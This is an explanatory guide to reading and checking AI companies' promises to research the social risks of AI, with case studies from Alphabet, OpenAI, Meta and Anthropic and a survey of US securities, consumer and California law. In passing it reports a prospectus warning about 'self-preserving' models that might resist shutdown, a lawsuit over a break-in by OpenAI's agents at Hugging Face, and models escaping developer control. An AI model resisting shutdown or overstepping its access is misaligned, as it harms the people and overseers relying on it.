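# How companies promise research on the social risks of AI, and how to check whether they did it

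## What counts as a commitment to research AI's social risks

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often say publicly that they are studying its effects on society, or that they will. They say so in letters to shareholders, essays by their chief executives, joint pledges to governments and the documents they file before selling shares. These statements are often casually worded, but they matter because governments have relied on them where they have not passed laws. In the summer of 2024, a year after the first joint pledges to the White House, voluntary promises were still the main tool of AI safety policy in the United States, according to Transformer's news article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

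Social risks of AI are possible harms to people and institutions, such as manipulation, job loss, discrimination, accidents and catastrophe. Official texts usually call these "societal risks" but differ on what they include. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out those first pledges, gives bias, discrimination and privacy as examples and lists biological weapons and cyberattacks separately. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes fraud and financial instability among its priorities and also monitors the labour market and the information ecosystem. A company could therefore study bias for years and truthfully report that it works on societal risks without having done any research on job loss. Anyone judging a promise must first note which harm the company named.

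A research commitment is a public statement that a company will study a social risk of AI or pay others to study it. A promise about conduct concerns how the company will build, test or release a product, and a company can keep either kind of promise while neglecting the other. If a company promises to red-team a new model before release, meaning that experts will attack it to find dangerous behaviour, a checker asks whether they did so before the release. If a company promises to study how chatbots manipulate people, the checker looks for a study with a method and findings.

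A single commitment often combines research with other work. The first of the eight White House commitments is red-teaming, but its text also includes a promise of research into how AI systems reach their decisions. The seventh has research on societal risks in its heading, but its text also covers "empowering trust and safety teams" and protecting children, which a company could do without any research. The eighth concerns AI systems that help with climate change and cancer. It falls outside the definition because it is research with AI, not research on AI's social risks.

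Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which no law requires the company to make. Follow-through here means evidence that the promised research, spending or publication took place.

### Where the promises appear

Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote the *2017 Founders' Letter*, an annual public letter to shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In it, he raised questions about AI's effects on employment, its fairness, its safety and its power to manipulate people, and assured shareholders that "serious thought and research" was going into all of them.

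Chief executives write essays for lawmakers, rivals and the general public. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a 3,800-word essay calling for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta replied within days. Amodei's requests concern conduct, much of it other people's, rather than research. The closest Anthropic came to a research promise that week was a plan to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which it published in a company post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

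According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, "We are committed to studying this disruption", meaning the economic disruption that AI may bring, and mentioned $200 million for work with governments on the subject. A prospectus is the document (form S-1 in the United States) that a company files with the securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, and its readers are investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had little to tell everyone else about the risks to them.

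Companies make joint pledges to governments, which announce them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised, among other things, "to prioritize research on societal risks" from their most capable models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, shows this promise near the end of a list of eight practices that repeats the White House list almost item for item.

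At Seoul, each company mainly promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks deal mostly with conduct and only a little with research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, identifies three policies that include an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. The companies may revise these policies as they come to understand the risks better. Under the Seoul text, companies must also "continually invest" in their ability to assess risk, but the text doesn't specify an amount.

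Companies announce funds and teams to the press and to researchers, who may apply or join. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* that Anthropic launched its Economic Futures Program in June 2025 with a plan for 20 to 50 research grants of up to $50,000 each, plus free use of its AI products. The grants would total at most $2.5 million. Promises of this kind are probably the easiest to check, because they include a number and the recipients can confirm that they received the money.

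### Why companies make them

Regulation is one reason companies make these commitments. The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration said new laws would be necessary. A company that signs before the rules are settled shows good faith, and it may help to set the practice that later rules copy. An Amazon vice-president quoted by Transformer described the commitments as a foundation for the industry's work with policymakers.

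Attracting recruits and customers is another motive. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) argues that a reputation for safety probably makes both easier to attract, and that safety research also limits the damage to a company's reputation if its model plays a part in a large accident. Anthropic's founders made a similar case to investors, presenting devotion to the company's mission as a competitive advantage that helps it hire, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, on the Greek business site newmoney. Albergotti reports that critics accuse Anthropic of using safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its valuation.

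Companies may also be sincerely concerned about AI's risks, though such concern is hard to measure. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. Even so, the three researchers left values out of their analysis because they could not tell how such values would affect which topics the companies research, and they thought rising financial stakes might make the companies more profit-driven.

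The researchers sorted 80 safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with better ways of training models on human feedback, a technique that began as a safety measure and also makes chatbots more helpful to paying users. The researchers found no papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and saw little reason to expect the companies' incentives to study those risks to grow. The count is weak evidence that companies study what also serves the product, because it covers only technical safety, leaving out jobs and most other social questions, and omits unpublished work. Some topics are also safer to publish on than others. Still, the count gives checkers some reason to watch promises of research that wouldn't benefit the product most closely, even if the company made them sincerely.

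### Why outsiders find them hard to check

Anthropic conceded in its September post that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". This makes a company's promise hard to check, because the company also holds most of the information a checker would need.

Researchers need data first. To find out whether a chatbot shifts its users' opinions, for example, they would ideally study real conversations, which the company holds. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a precedent in social media. Most platforms gave researchers extensive access to data in the mid-2010s, then cut it back after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. Researchers could still collect public pages with automated tools, but those who also relied on official access had reason to fear losing it if they published the results.

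The companies also employ many of the people able to do the work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) lists skilled staff, along with data and computing power, among the resources that let a few corporations influence which topics AI research covers and which it leaves out. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) disagreed about company research. One, a policy manager at a nonprofit, warned that much of the evidence comes from firms with a business interest in making their models look extremely robust. Another wanted companies to work more like academics when their research is risky or they want it to be rigorous. Company research may be biased, but a checker cannot simply discard it, because company researchers may be the only ones with access to the relevant data.

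Outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them about the budget. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The same month, it disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research had gone to safety in one sample week in July, as The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reported. Companies use computing power to train, study and run AI models, and it is one of their largest costs. The 6% is a share of the computing power used for research only, so the same amount of safety work would be a smaller share of all the computing power Anthropic uses.

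Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep research secret. Delaney and colleagues point out that they may hold back work that would help attackers or competitors, though they may also just not bother to write a paper. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold sensitive commercial information when the harm of publishing it would outweigh the benefit to society, but they should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. A lack of publications is therefore only weak evidence that a company did no research, though it gives no reason to believe that the company did any.

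*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the safety frameworks of twelve companies and concluded that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour and found an average of 52%. A low score can mean that a company did little or that it disclosed little, so Wang, Huang and colleagues ask companies to publish, unprompted, how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

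### From 2018 to 2026

Brin's letter has 2017 in its title but appeared in April 2018, and The Register's *Google founder Sergey Brin promises to protect humanity from AI* (2018) covered it on 30 April. Seven companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more did so on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Chinese, Emirati, American and European firms signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. More organisations had joined by February 2025. In 2026 the companies began to release figures about their own work. On 16 September OpenAI promised to report regularly on unexpected behaviour by its AI, and a day later Anthropic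 published its measurements, including the share of compute for safety. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October, and the share offering was expected in November, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

### The order of work for a checker

1. Read the wording. Write down who promised what, about which risk and by when, and whether the sentence concerns research already under way or research still to come.
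2. Weigh the document. Its type determines who can hold the company to the promise, and how much the company's lawyers are likely to have trimmed it.
3. Read the company's own progress report, if there is one, and list the promises missing from it.
4. Set the criteria. Break the promise into indicators, which are yes-or-no questions that a second person could score the same way. Take them from the original promise, because a company's progress report tends to favour the parts it has fulfilled.
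5. Check the compute, the money and the publications. A share of compute means little without its baseline. With money, an announcement is a different thing from a payment. With publications, the question is whether the papers address the risk that the company named.
6. Weigh any outside assessment. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to its staff, systems or data. Find out what the assessor could see, who paid, and whether the company could remove anything before publication.
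7. Watch for changes, and keep a dated copy of the original text. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach, on condition that they explain the reasons in public.

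## Reading the wording of a promise

Readers can check a promise only as precisely as the company worded it, so checking starts with copying the exact sentence and its date from the company's own page. Most such sentences are short, and a hurried reader assumes missing details, such as a team, a budget or a plan to publish, without noticing. Eight questions help separate what the company wrote from what the reader assumed.

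1. Who acts? Find the subject of the verb. "We" in a chief executive's essay may mean the company, the whole industry or everybody.
2. What will they study? Look for a named harm. If the sentence also covers other activities, the company can do the easiest one, as with the seventh White House commitment.
3. With what resources? The answer could be money, staff, compute or access to data.
4. Against which baseline? A baseline is the quantity of which a promised share is a share. OpenAI once promised 20% of its compute to safety research, and a fifth of what a company has today is much less than a fifth of what it will have in four years. Words like "more" and "redouble" need a baseline too.
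5. By when? Failing a deadline, look at the tense, which shows whether the author is reporting work or promising it.
6. What will the company publish? Note whether it undertakes to publish unwelcome results.
7. Who checks? Note also what happens if the checker finds a breach.
8. What lets the company out? Look for conditions, a right to revise, and steps that wait on somebody else.

Few statements answer all eight questions, and some don't need to. A baseline, for example, matters only if the company promised a share or an increase. The actor, the subject and the date matter most, because without them it is hard to say what evidence would count against the promise. A blank answer describes only the wording, since the company may have a large research programme that its founder didn't mention.

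"We will" is a promise, and "we intend" is weaker. "I expect" is a forecast, which can be wrong without anyone breaking their word. "We'll need to" describes a necessity without committing the company to meet it. All four phrases appear in the texts below, sometimes within a few lines of each other.

### "Serious thought and research"

In his letter for 2017, Sergey Brin described Google's uses of AI, from captioning over a billion YouTube videos to helping doctors diagnose eye disease. He then asked about AI's effect on employment, its fairness, and how we can understand what these systems are doing "under the hood." He also asked, "How might they manipulate people? Are they safe?" He answered all five questions with one sentence: "There is serious thought and research going into all of these issues."

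Brin didn't specify who was doing the work. He wrote "there is", so the thinkers and researchers could be at Google, at universities or in government. Read literally, his answer would be true even if Alphabet had never employed anyone to study manipulation, as long as a few academics elsewhere had studied it. "Thought and research" could also describe either a study or a conversation about one, and "serious" is the only indication of how much there was.

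Brin gave no budget, so there is nothing to compare with a baseline. He gave no date, and he used the present tense, which means he was describing work under way rather than promising to start any. He mentioned no results, past or expected, and no one who would check. He also included no exceptions, though having promised so little, he hardly needed any.

Brin's letter gives no figures for research on how the machines might affect people, although it gives exact ones for what they could do. In the text Alphabet published, he compares the 100 million operations per second of Google's first computers with the 180 trillion of its newest chips, and mentions that Waymo's self-driving cars had covered 5 million miles of testing. Since he included these figures, the need to keep a founders' letter readable probably doesn't explain the omission.

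After the one-sentence answer he continued with safety alone, which for him ran from fears of "sci-fi style sentience" to testing whether self-driving cars work properly. He then introduced "a few of our noteworthy initiatives on AI safety". Here at last there is an actor, in the word "our". The reprint in Pulse's *Silicon Valley has outgrown the time of being 'wide-eyed and idealistic'* gives the four items:

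- *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a Google blog post about technical research problems
- DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit at Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind
- PAIR, a Google research initiative on how people and AI systems work together
- Partnership on AI, a body that Google and other technology companies set up jointly

Brin presented all four programmes as safety work, so none was dedicated to manipulation, employment or fairness. One of them may well have covered manipulation, and the name of DeepMind's unit suggests a wide remit, but a shareholder could not have learned this from the letter. The letter's wording also can't show what became of the four programmes, which would have to be checked by looking at the programmes themselves and their funding.

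The Register read more into the letter than Brin had written. Its otherwise sarcastic article had a headline saying he "promises to protect humanity from AI", and it reported that he had promised Alphabet would consider the "legitimate and pertinent issues" people were raising. Brin had written only that people were raising such issues and that the discussion was important. He described deep responsibility, care and humility as "Alphabet's goal". A checker who started from the headline would be testing a promise Brin never made. Pulse's article more fairly took the letter as a marked change of tone in someone who had at times dismissed public worries as "hypothetical situations", but a change of tone does not by itself commit anyone to anything.

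Taken literally, Brin's sentence is probably not a research commitment. But he was writing to Alphabet's owners on the company's behalf, and he followed the sentence with a list of Alphabet's projects, so most shareholders would have understood him to mean that Alphabet was studying all five questions. It makes sense to write down both readings and test the shareholders' reading, because that one can be shown to be false. It would be false if Alphabet had no research on manipulation in the spring of 2018.

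A company's next annual letter offers a quick first check of whether the company still has a promise in mind. In Alphabet's *2018 Founders' Letter*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not return to the question of how AI might manipulate people. The closest topics he covered were misinformation and election interference on Google's platforms, which mostly involve people deceiving other people. On AI, he pointed to seven promises about conduct, the principles Google had announced the year before, and called them "concrete standards" that governed its research and products. He also promised money, including $300 million for journalism and $1 billion for housing around San Francisco, but none for research on the social risks of AI.

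### Leaders' letters and essays compared

OpenAI wrote its Charter in 2018, the year of Brin's letter. Its central research sentence begins, "We are committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe". The Charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's sentence is better than Brin's because it has an actor, a research topic and a verb of commitment. OpenAI also said it would promote the adoption of such research by others in the field.

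The word "required" is ambiguous. If it means all the research that turns out to be necessary, OpenAI promised to solve the problem, which nobody could be sure of doing. If it means the research that OpenAI thinks necessary at any given time, the company decides for itself how much research it has to do. The Charter gives no amount or date that would help a reader choose between these meanings. It is more specific about publication. OpenAI was then publishing most of its research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this and sharing safety research to become more important. A later drop in OpenAI's publications would therefore not break the Charter, though a drop in its published safety research would be harder to reconcile with it.

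Another promise in OpenAI's Charter is more definite than the research sentence because it has a trigger. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but an outsider could at least argue about whether the moment had come.

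Eight years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out a new list in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The part on research has shrunk to a remark that OpenAI needs to make safe systems and "continue to do great work on technical alignment", which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. "Great" is praise, and an outsider could hardly show that the company had failed to "continue". Altman added that OpenAI would work with companies, governments and others on the new risks of AI and make "significant use" of the money and other resources of its foundation, the nonprofit that holds a stake in the company. He also kept the right to change the principles and promised to be open about when, how and why they change. This is better than allowing changes without explanation, because a checker can look for the explanation.

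OpenAI's mission statement shows why the date of a document matters. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had reworded the statement six times over nine annual tax filings and removed the last references to safety in the 2025 form. A mission statement is not a research promise, but someone who uses a new mission statement to interpret an old promise, or the reverse, may misjudge what the company meant.

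Mark Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, has the least to analyse. He argued that everyone should have a personal AI system of more than human ability. He acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing them and careful about which models it releases for anyone to use and modify. This is a weak statement about Meta's conduct, and he didn't write that Meta would study anything. He mentioned job loss only as a result of what other companies want, which he described as automating all valuable work and leaving humanity living "on a dole of its output". When a company mentions a risk only as part of its rivals' plans, readers can easily miscount it as one the company has acknowledged for itself.

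Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, contains a statement about research and a separate promise about outside access. In the research statement, he says Anthropic has "always devoted a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, addressing them, informing the public about them and arguing for regulation. The risks he names are losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, but not manipulation.

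A reader can't use the phrase as a measurement because Amodei didn't say whether "efforts" means staff, money or compute, or how much of the fraction goes to studying as opposed to lobbying and public relations. He linked "studying" to a piece of alignment research and "informing" to a redacted risk report. The links are evidence that such work exists, but not of how large it is. The 6% of research compute that Anthropic disclosed five days later doesn't settle whether his claim is true, because readers may disagree about whether 6% is substantial, and he may have meant staff rather than compute.

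| Question | Alphabet, letter for 2017 | OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | Meta, July 2025 | Altman, April 2026 | Amodei, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | No one, until "our" initiatives on safety | OpenAI | Meta | OpenAI, partly with others | Anthropic |
| What will they study? | Jobs, inner workings, fairness, manipulation, safety | How to make AGI safe | Nothing; the sentence concerns reducing risk | Technical alignment | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption |
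| With what resources? | No answer | No answer for research | No answer | "Significant use" of its foundation's resources, for work on new risks | A "substantial fraction" of efforts |
| Against which baseline? | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | "Efforts", without a unit |
| By when? | Already under way | No date | No date | No date | Past and present work; no date ahead |
| What will they publish? | No answer | Safety research, with less publishing overall | No answer | Changes to the principles | Information on risks, amount open |
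| Who checks? | No one | No one | No one | No one | Outside evaluators, for safety practices |
| What lets the company out? | Nothing to get out of | Safety and security concerns, for publishing | Its own judgement of what is careful | A right to update its positions, with reasons | Nothing specific for research |

The row on dates has the least in it, because none of these leaders promised a piece of research by a particular day. The only entry in the row on checkers is Amodei's promise about access.

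That promise does much better on the same questions. Anthropic commits, alone and "now", to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators are to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists further details from the essay: desks in the offices, entry badges, company computers, and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. The evaluators may publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company may remove sensitive information, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The promise still does not specify the number of evaluators or a minimum term. Even so, an outsider could find out within months whether Anthropic had started, and Amodei's *We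 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that it had.

Infobae also pointed out that this commitment doesn't include slowing down, which was Amodei's main demand of companies. His only unilateral step is to let others watch. His plan for slowing down depends on other companies, on the US government, which would have to exempt competitors from antitrust law so that they can coordinate, and eventually on authoritarian states. When a plan has several steps, it helps to ask the eight questions about each one separately, because firm language about the step the company controls can make the others seem equally firm.

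Small differences in wording matter even in a fairly precise promise. In the essay, the access is "ongoing" and "employee-like". In Amodei's X post announcing the essay, as quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), it is "permanent" and "employee-level". Employee-like access can fall well short of an employee's, and ongoing access can end. Altman replied the same day that evaluators with employee-like access were a great idea and that "we will do the same", with more to follow soon. He gave no date or details, so his promise is no clearer than the one he was copying.

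On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI said assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months. This is hard to reconcile with "permanent, employee-level", though "employee-like" leaves OpenAI some room to argue. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord on superintelligence and didn't mention Altman's pledge. A company with several overlapping promises can choose which one to be judged by, but a checker who has kept the earlier wording can still judge the company by that.

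### Is vague wording a fault?

Critics of these texts argue that vague wording benefits the companies, which get credit for concern while taking on few obligations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI's risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, was about to sell shares and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter on the same subject, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that all of Amodei's proposals have "the vague shape of a good idea" and fail when examined in detail. His example is Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while evaluators invited in by a company have no similar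 penalties to back them up.

Karpf's point about penalties is good, and it is the reason to ask what happens after a checker finds a breach. The rest of his argument is weaker evidence about motive. He shows that Anthropic had an interest in looking responsible, but not that it chose loose wording for that purpose, and the proposal he attacks in most detail is also the most specific one in the essay.

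Critics of Zuckerberg's letter draw stronger conclusions from less evidence. TechRepublic's *Mark Zuckerberg* treats the brevity of his remarks on safety as a clue to self-interest. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Is Out of Ideas* (2025) asks what Meta will do about deepfake pornography and harassment, suggests that his honest answer would be "TBD", and finds no evidence that he has thought any of it through. But a short letter is poor evidence of what a company has or hasn't thought about, and a long document is not much better. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's concession in his essay that, although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

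Amodei openly wants the reputation. In his November essay he argues that its value in hiring drives a "race to the top", as competitors copy the practices that win recruits. He asks recruits who join because of a good practice to tell the companies they turned down. If this works as he describes, a good reputation does some good beyond Anthropic. But it depends on recruits being able to tell a company that has the practice from one that only talks about it. His theory therefore supports more exact promises, because recruits can't tell the difference from a phrase like "a substantial fraction of our efforts", which a rival could publish too.

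The companies can reasonably reply that nobody can promise the results of research. Anthropic's alignment researchers write on their blog that they want a thorough understanding of whether alignment methods work before AI becomes too powerful. They think they are unlikely to gain it in time, and even less likely to know if they have. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whose group studies ways to slow AI development, shares some of this pessimism. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response to Amodei's second essay, he expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and he calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous". If the work is this uncertain, a company can honestly promise only to try, and promising a solution by a certain date would be naive or dishonest.

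Altman's principles suggest a related defence, that the right subject to study changes over time. He recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and he now considers that worry misplaced. A detailed research plan based on it might have kept people on that work when OpenAI needed them elsewhere.

Both replies are good reasons for a company not to say what it will find, and the second is also a good reason not to fix its topics many years ahead. But neither explains why the company can't say who will do the work, what staff and money they will have, and when they will report. Effort is easier to specify than results because the company controls it. If anything, the uncertainty is a reason to promise publication whatever the outcome, because the public would want to know if an attempt to understand a risk had failed.

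Brin could have made such a promise in 2018 without predicting anything. For example, he might have written that five DeepMind researchers would study whether YouTube's recommendations change viewers' political opinions and publish their method and results by April 2019, even if they found no effect, and that a university group would review the data. He could have allowed for failure by adding that if privacy law prevented the study, Alphabet would explain this by the same date. This version needs no baseline because it doesn't promise a share of anything. The other seven questions all have answers, and a shareholder could have checked most of them a year later by looking for the paper.

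## How the type of document changes what a company says

The type of document determines who can sue a company over a false statement and what they would have to prove. Company lawyers know this, so a company may write boldly in an essay and cautiously in a prospectus a few weeks later. American law matters most here because most leading AI companies are American.

### Letters, essays and blog posts

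No special law governs a shareholder letter or a chief executive's essay. Investors who think one misled them must usually rely on Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. They have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, and that they relied on the statement and lost money. People who never bought or sold the company's securities can't sue under this rule, even if the company's AI harmed them.

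Most promises of research are too vague to support such a claim. US courts use the word "puffery" for praise and statements of good intentions that are too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer after the government found serious compliance failures. The company had told them it expected to keep allocating significant resources to compliance. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the company's statements were too generic. Amodei's "substantial fraction" of Anthropic's efforts is about as specific as Cigna's wording, and Brin's "serious thought and research" is vaguer than either.

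If a company wrote that 40 of its researchers were studying manipulation when only four were, its staff records would show the statement to be false. The law therefore gives companies a reason to prefer vague wording, even when they don't intend to mislead anyone.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives plans and forecasts extra protection. A company is generally safe if it labels a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even if it adds no warnings, investors must prove that it knew the statement was false. "We will study manipulation" can qualify for this protection, but "we are studying manipulation" cannot because it describes the present. The act covers only companies that already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so Alphabet had this protection for its letters, but Anthropic did not have it for Amodei's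 September 2026 essay.

### Prospectuses and annual reports

Congress excluded first share offerings from the protection for forward-looking statements. Also, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued under a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, can sue over an important false statement or misleading omission in it. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't.

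Section 11 applies to the text as it stood when the registration statement took effect, so it doesn't cover a sentence that appeared only in an earlier draft. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, the company warned that the information was incomplete and might change. By 17 November it had reached *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the final prospectus is dated 18 November, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, a guide for share buyers. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to a sentence from the October press coverage should first check that it is still in the final version.

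After listing, a company must file an annual report, Form 10-K, which its chief executive and finance chief certify. The protection for forward-looking statements applies to this report, and investors who sue usually have to prove intent or recklessness. The company must still describe its material risks, and a risk factor can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2019 it paid $100 million to settle the SEC's case over this.

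News reports differ on Anthropic's warning about "self-preserving" models, which might, for example, resist being shut down. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, in International Business Times, reports that the warning concerns advanced future systems, not Claude's current behaviour. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, in the outlet's Australian edition, reports that some models have already shown such behaviour. The difference matters legally and scientifically, and readers can settle which account is right only by checking the wording of the filing itself.

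### Consumer law and California's AI law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices that is separate from securities law. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and the ban covers blog posts and advertisements as well as formal documents. But consumers can't sue under it themselves, and puffery usually doesn't violate the ban either.

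Google's history shows which statements can get a company into legal trouble. Its 2004 prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The FTC instead pursued Google over privacy. It charged the company with deception in 2011 and brought another case in 2012 over users of Apple's Safari browser, according to the L.A. Times. Google settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing and paid $22.5 million in the Safari case. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can fine one that then breaks a settlement order, as it accused Google of doing.

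In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC could use these documents to compare what the companies knew with what they told the public, which few outsiders can do. The subpoenas are demands for evidence and don't show that either company deceived anyone.

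California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a break-in by the company's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This claim is mainly about OpenAI's conduct, but the case could also show whether its public statements were accurate if the state compares the safeguards OpenAI described with those it had.

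California also has a law written for AI companies, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in force since January 2026. It bans developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Large developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million, must also not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The ban covers essays and posts as well as documents the law requires. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

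The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law would therefore not normally cover a false claim to be researching job loss, discrimination or everyday manipulation. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every quarter of an hour.

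Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, and California can penalise them for not following it. A company that put a research promise in its framework would give the state a way to enforce that promise. Since the company writes the framework, it can avoid this by making the promise in a blog post instead.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus contains a research commitment, a long list of warnings and very little about the cost of safety work. On AI's economic effects, Anthropic writes "We are committed to studying this disruption" and then lists work already under way, the Hindustan Times reports. It maintains an index of how people use Claude across the economy, and its researchers model AI's possible effect on the economy as a whole.

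Anthropic's statement is better than Brin's because it includes an actor, a specific harm and two projects that an outsider can look for. The claim that Anthropic maintains an index is a statement of present fact, so it would be false if there were no index. The claim that Anthropic is "committed" to the research is harder to challenge. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. By similar reasoning, an investor would probably have to show that Anthropic never meant to do the research, or hid a reason to doubt that it would. The commitment also doesn't specify how much research Anthropic will do or for how long.

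Anthropic also avoids promising success. It told investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve what it calls its Company Purpose, a term the L.A. Times found 42 times in the filing. It also wrote that it tries to reduce catastrophic risks but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". These disclaimers are standard in prospectuses. They mean that a failure to make AI safe would not by itself make the filing false, but they don't excuse false statements about work Anthropic says it is already doing.

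Anthropic gave no figure for safety spending in the confidential draft, which Reuters saw in September. But it told investors, according to the Hindustan Times, that the returns on safety work were unclear and that it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. Investors could tell from this that safety competed with other spending for money, but not what share it received.

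Journalists often cited the length of the risk section as a sign of how seriously Anthropic takes the danger. Their page counts come from different versions of the filing:

| Filing | Pages of risk factors | Total pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, confidential draft, September 2026 | About 80 | 261 (main body) | 31% |
| Anthropic, public S-1, 26 October 2026 | 93 | 335 | 28% |
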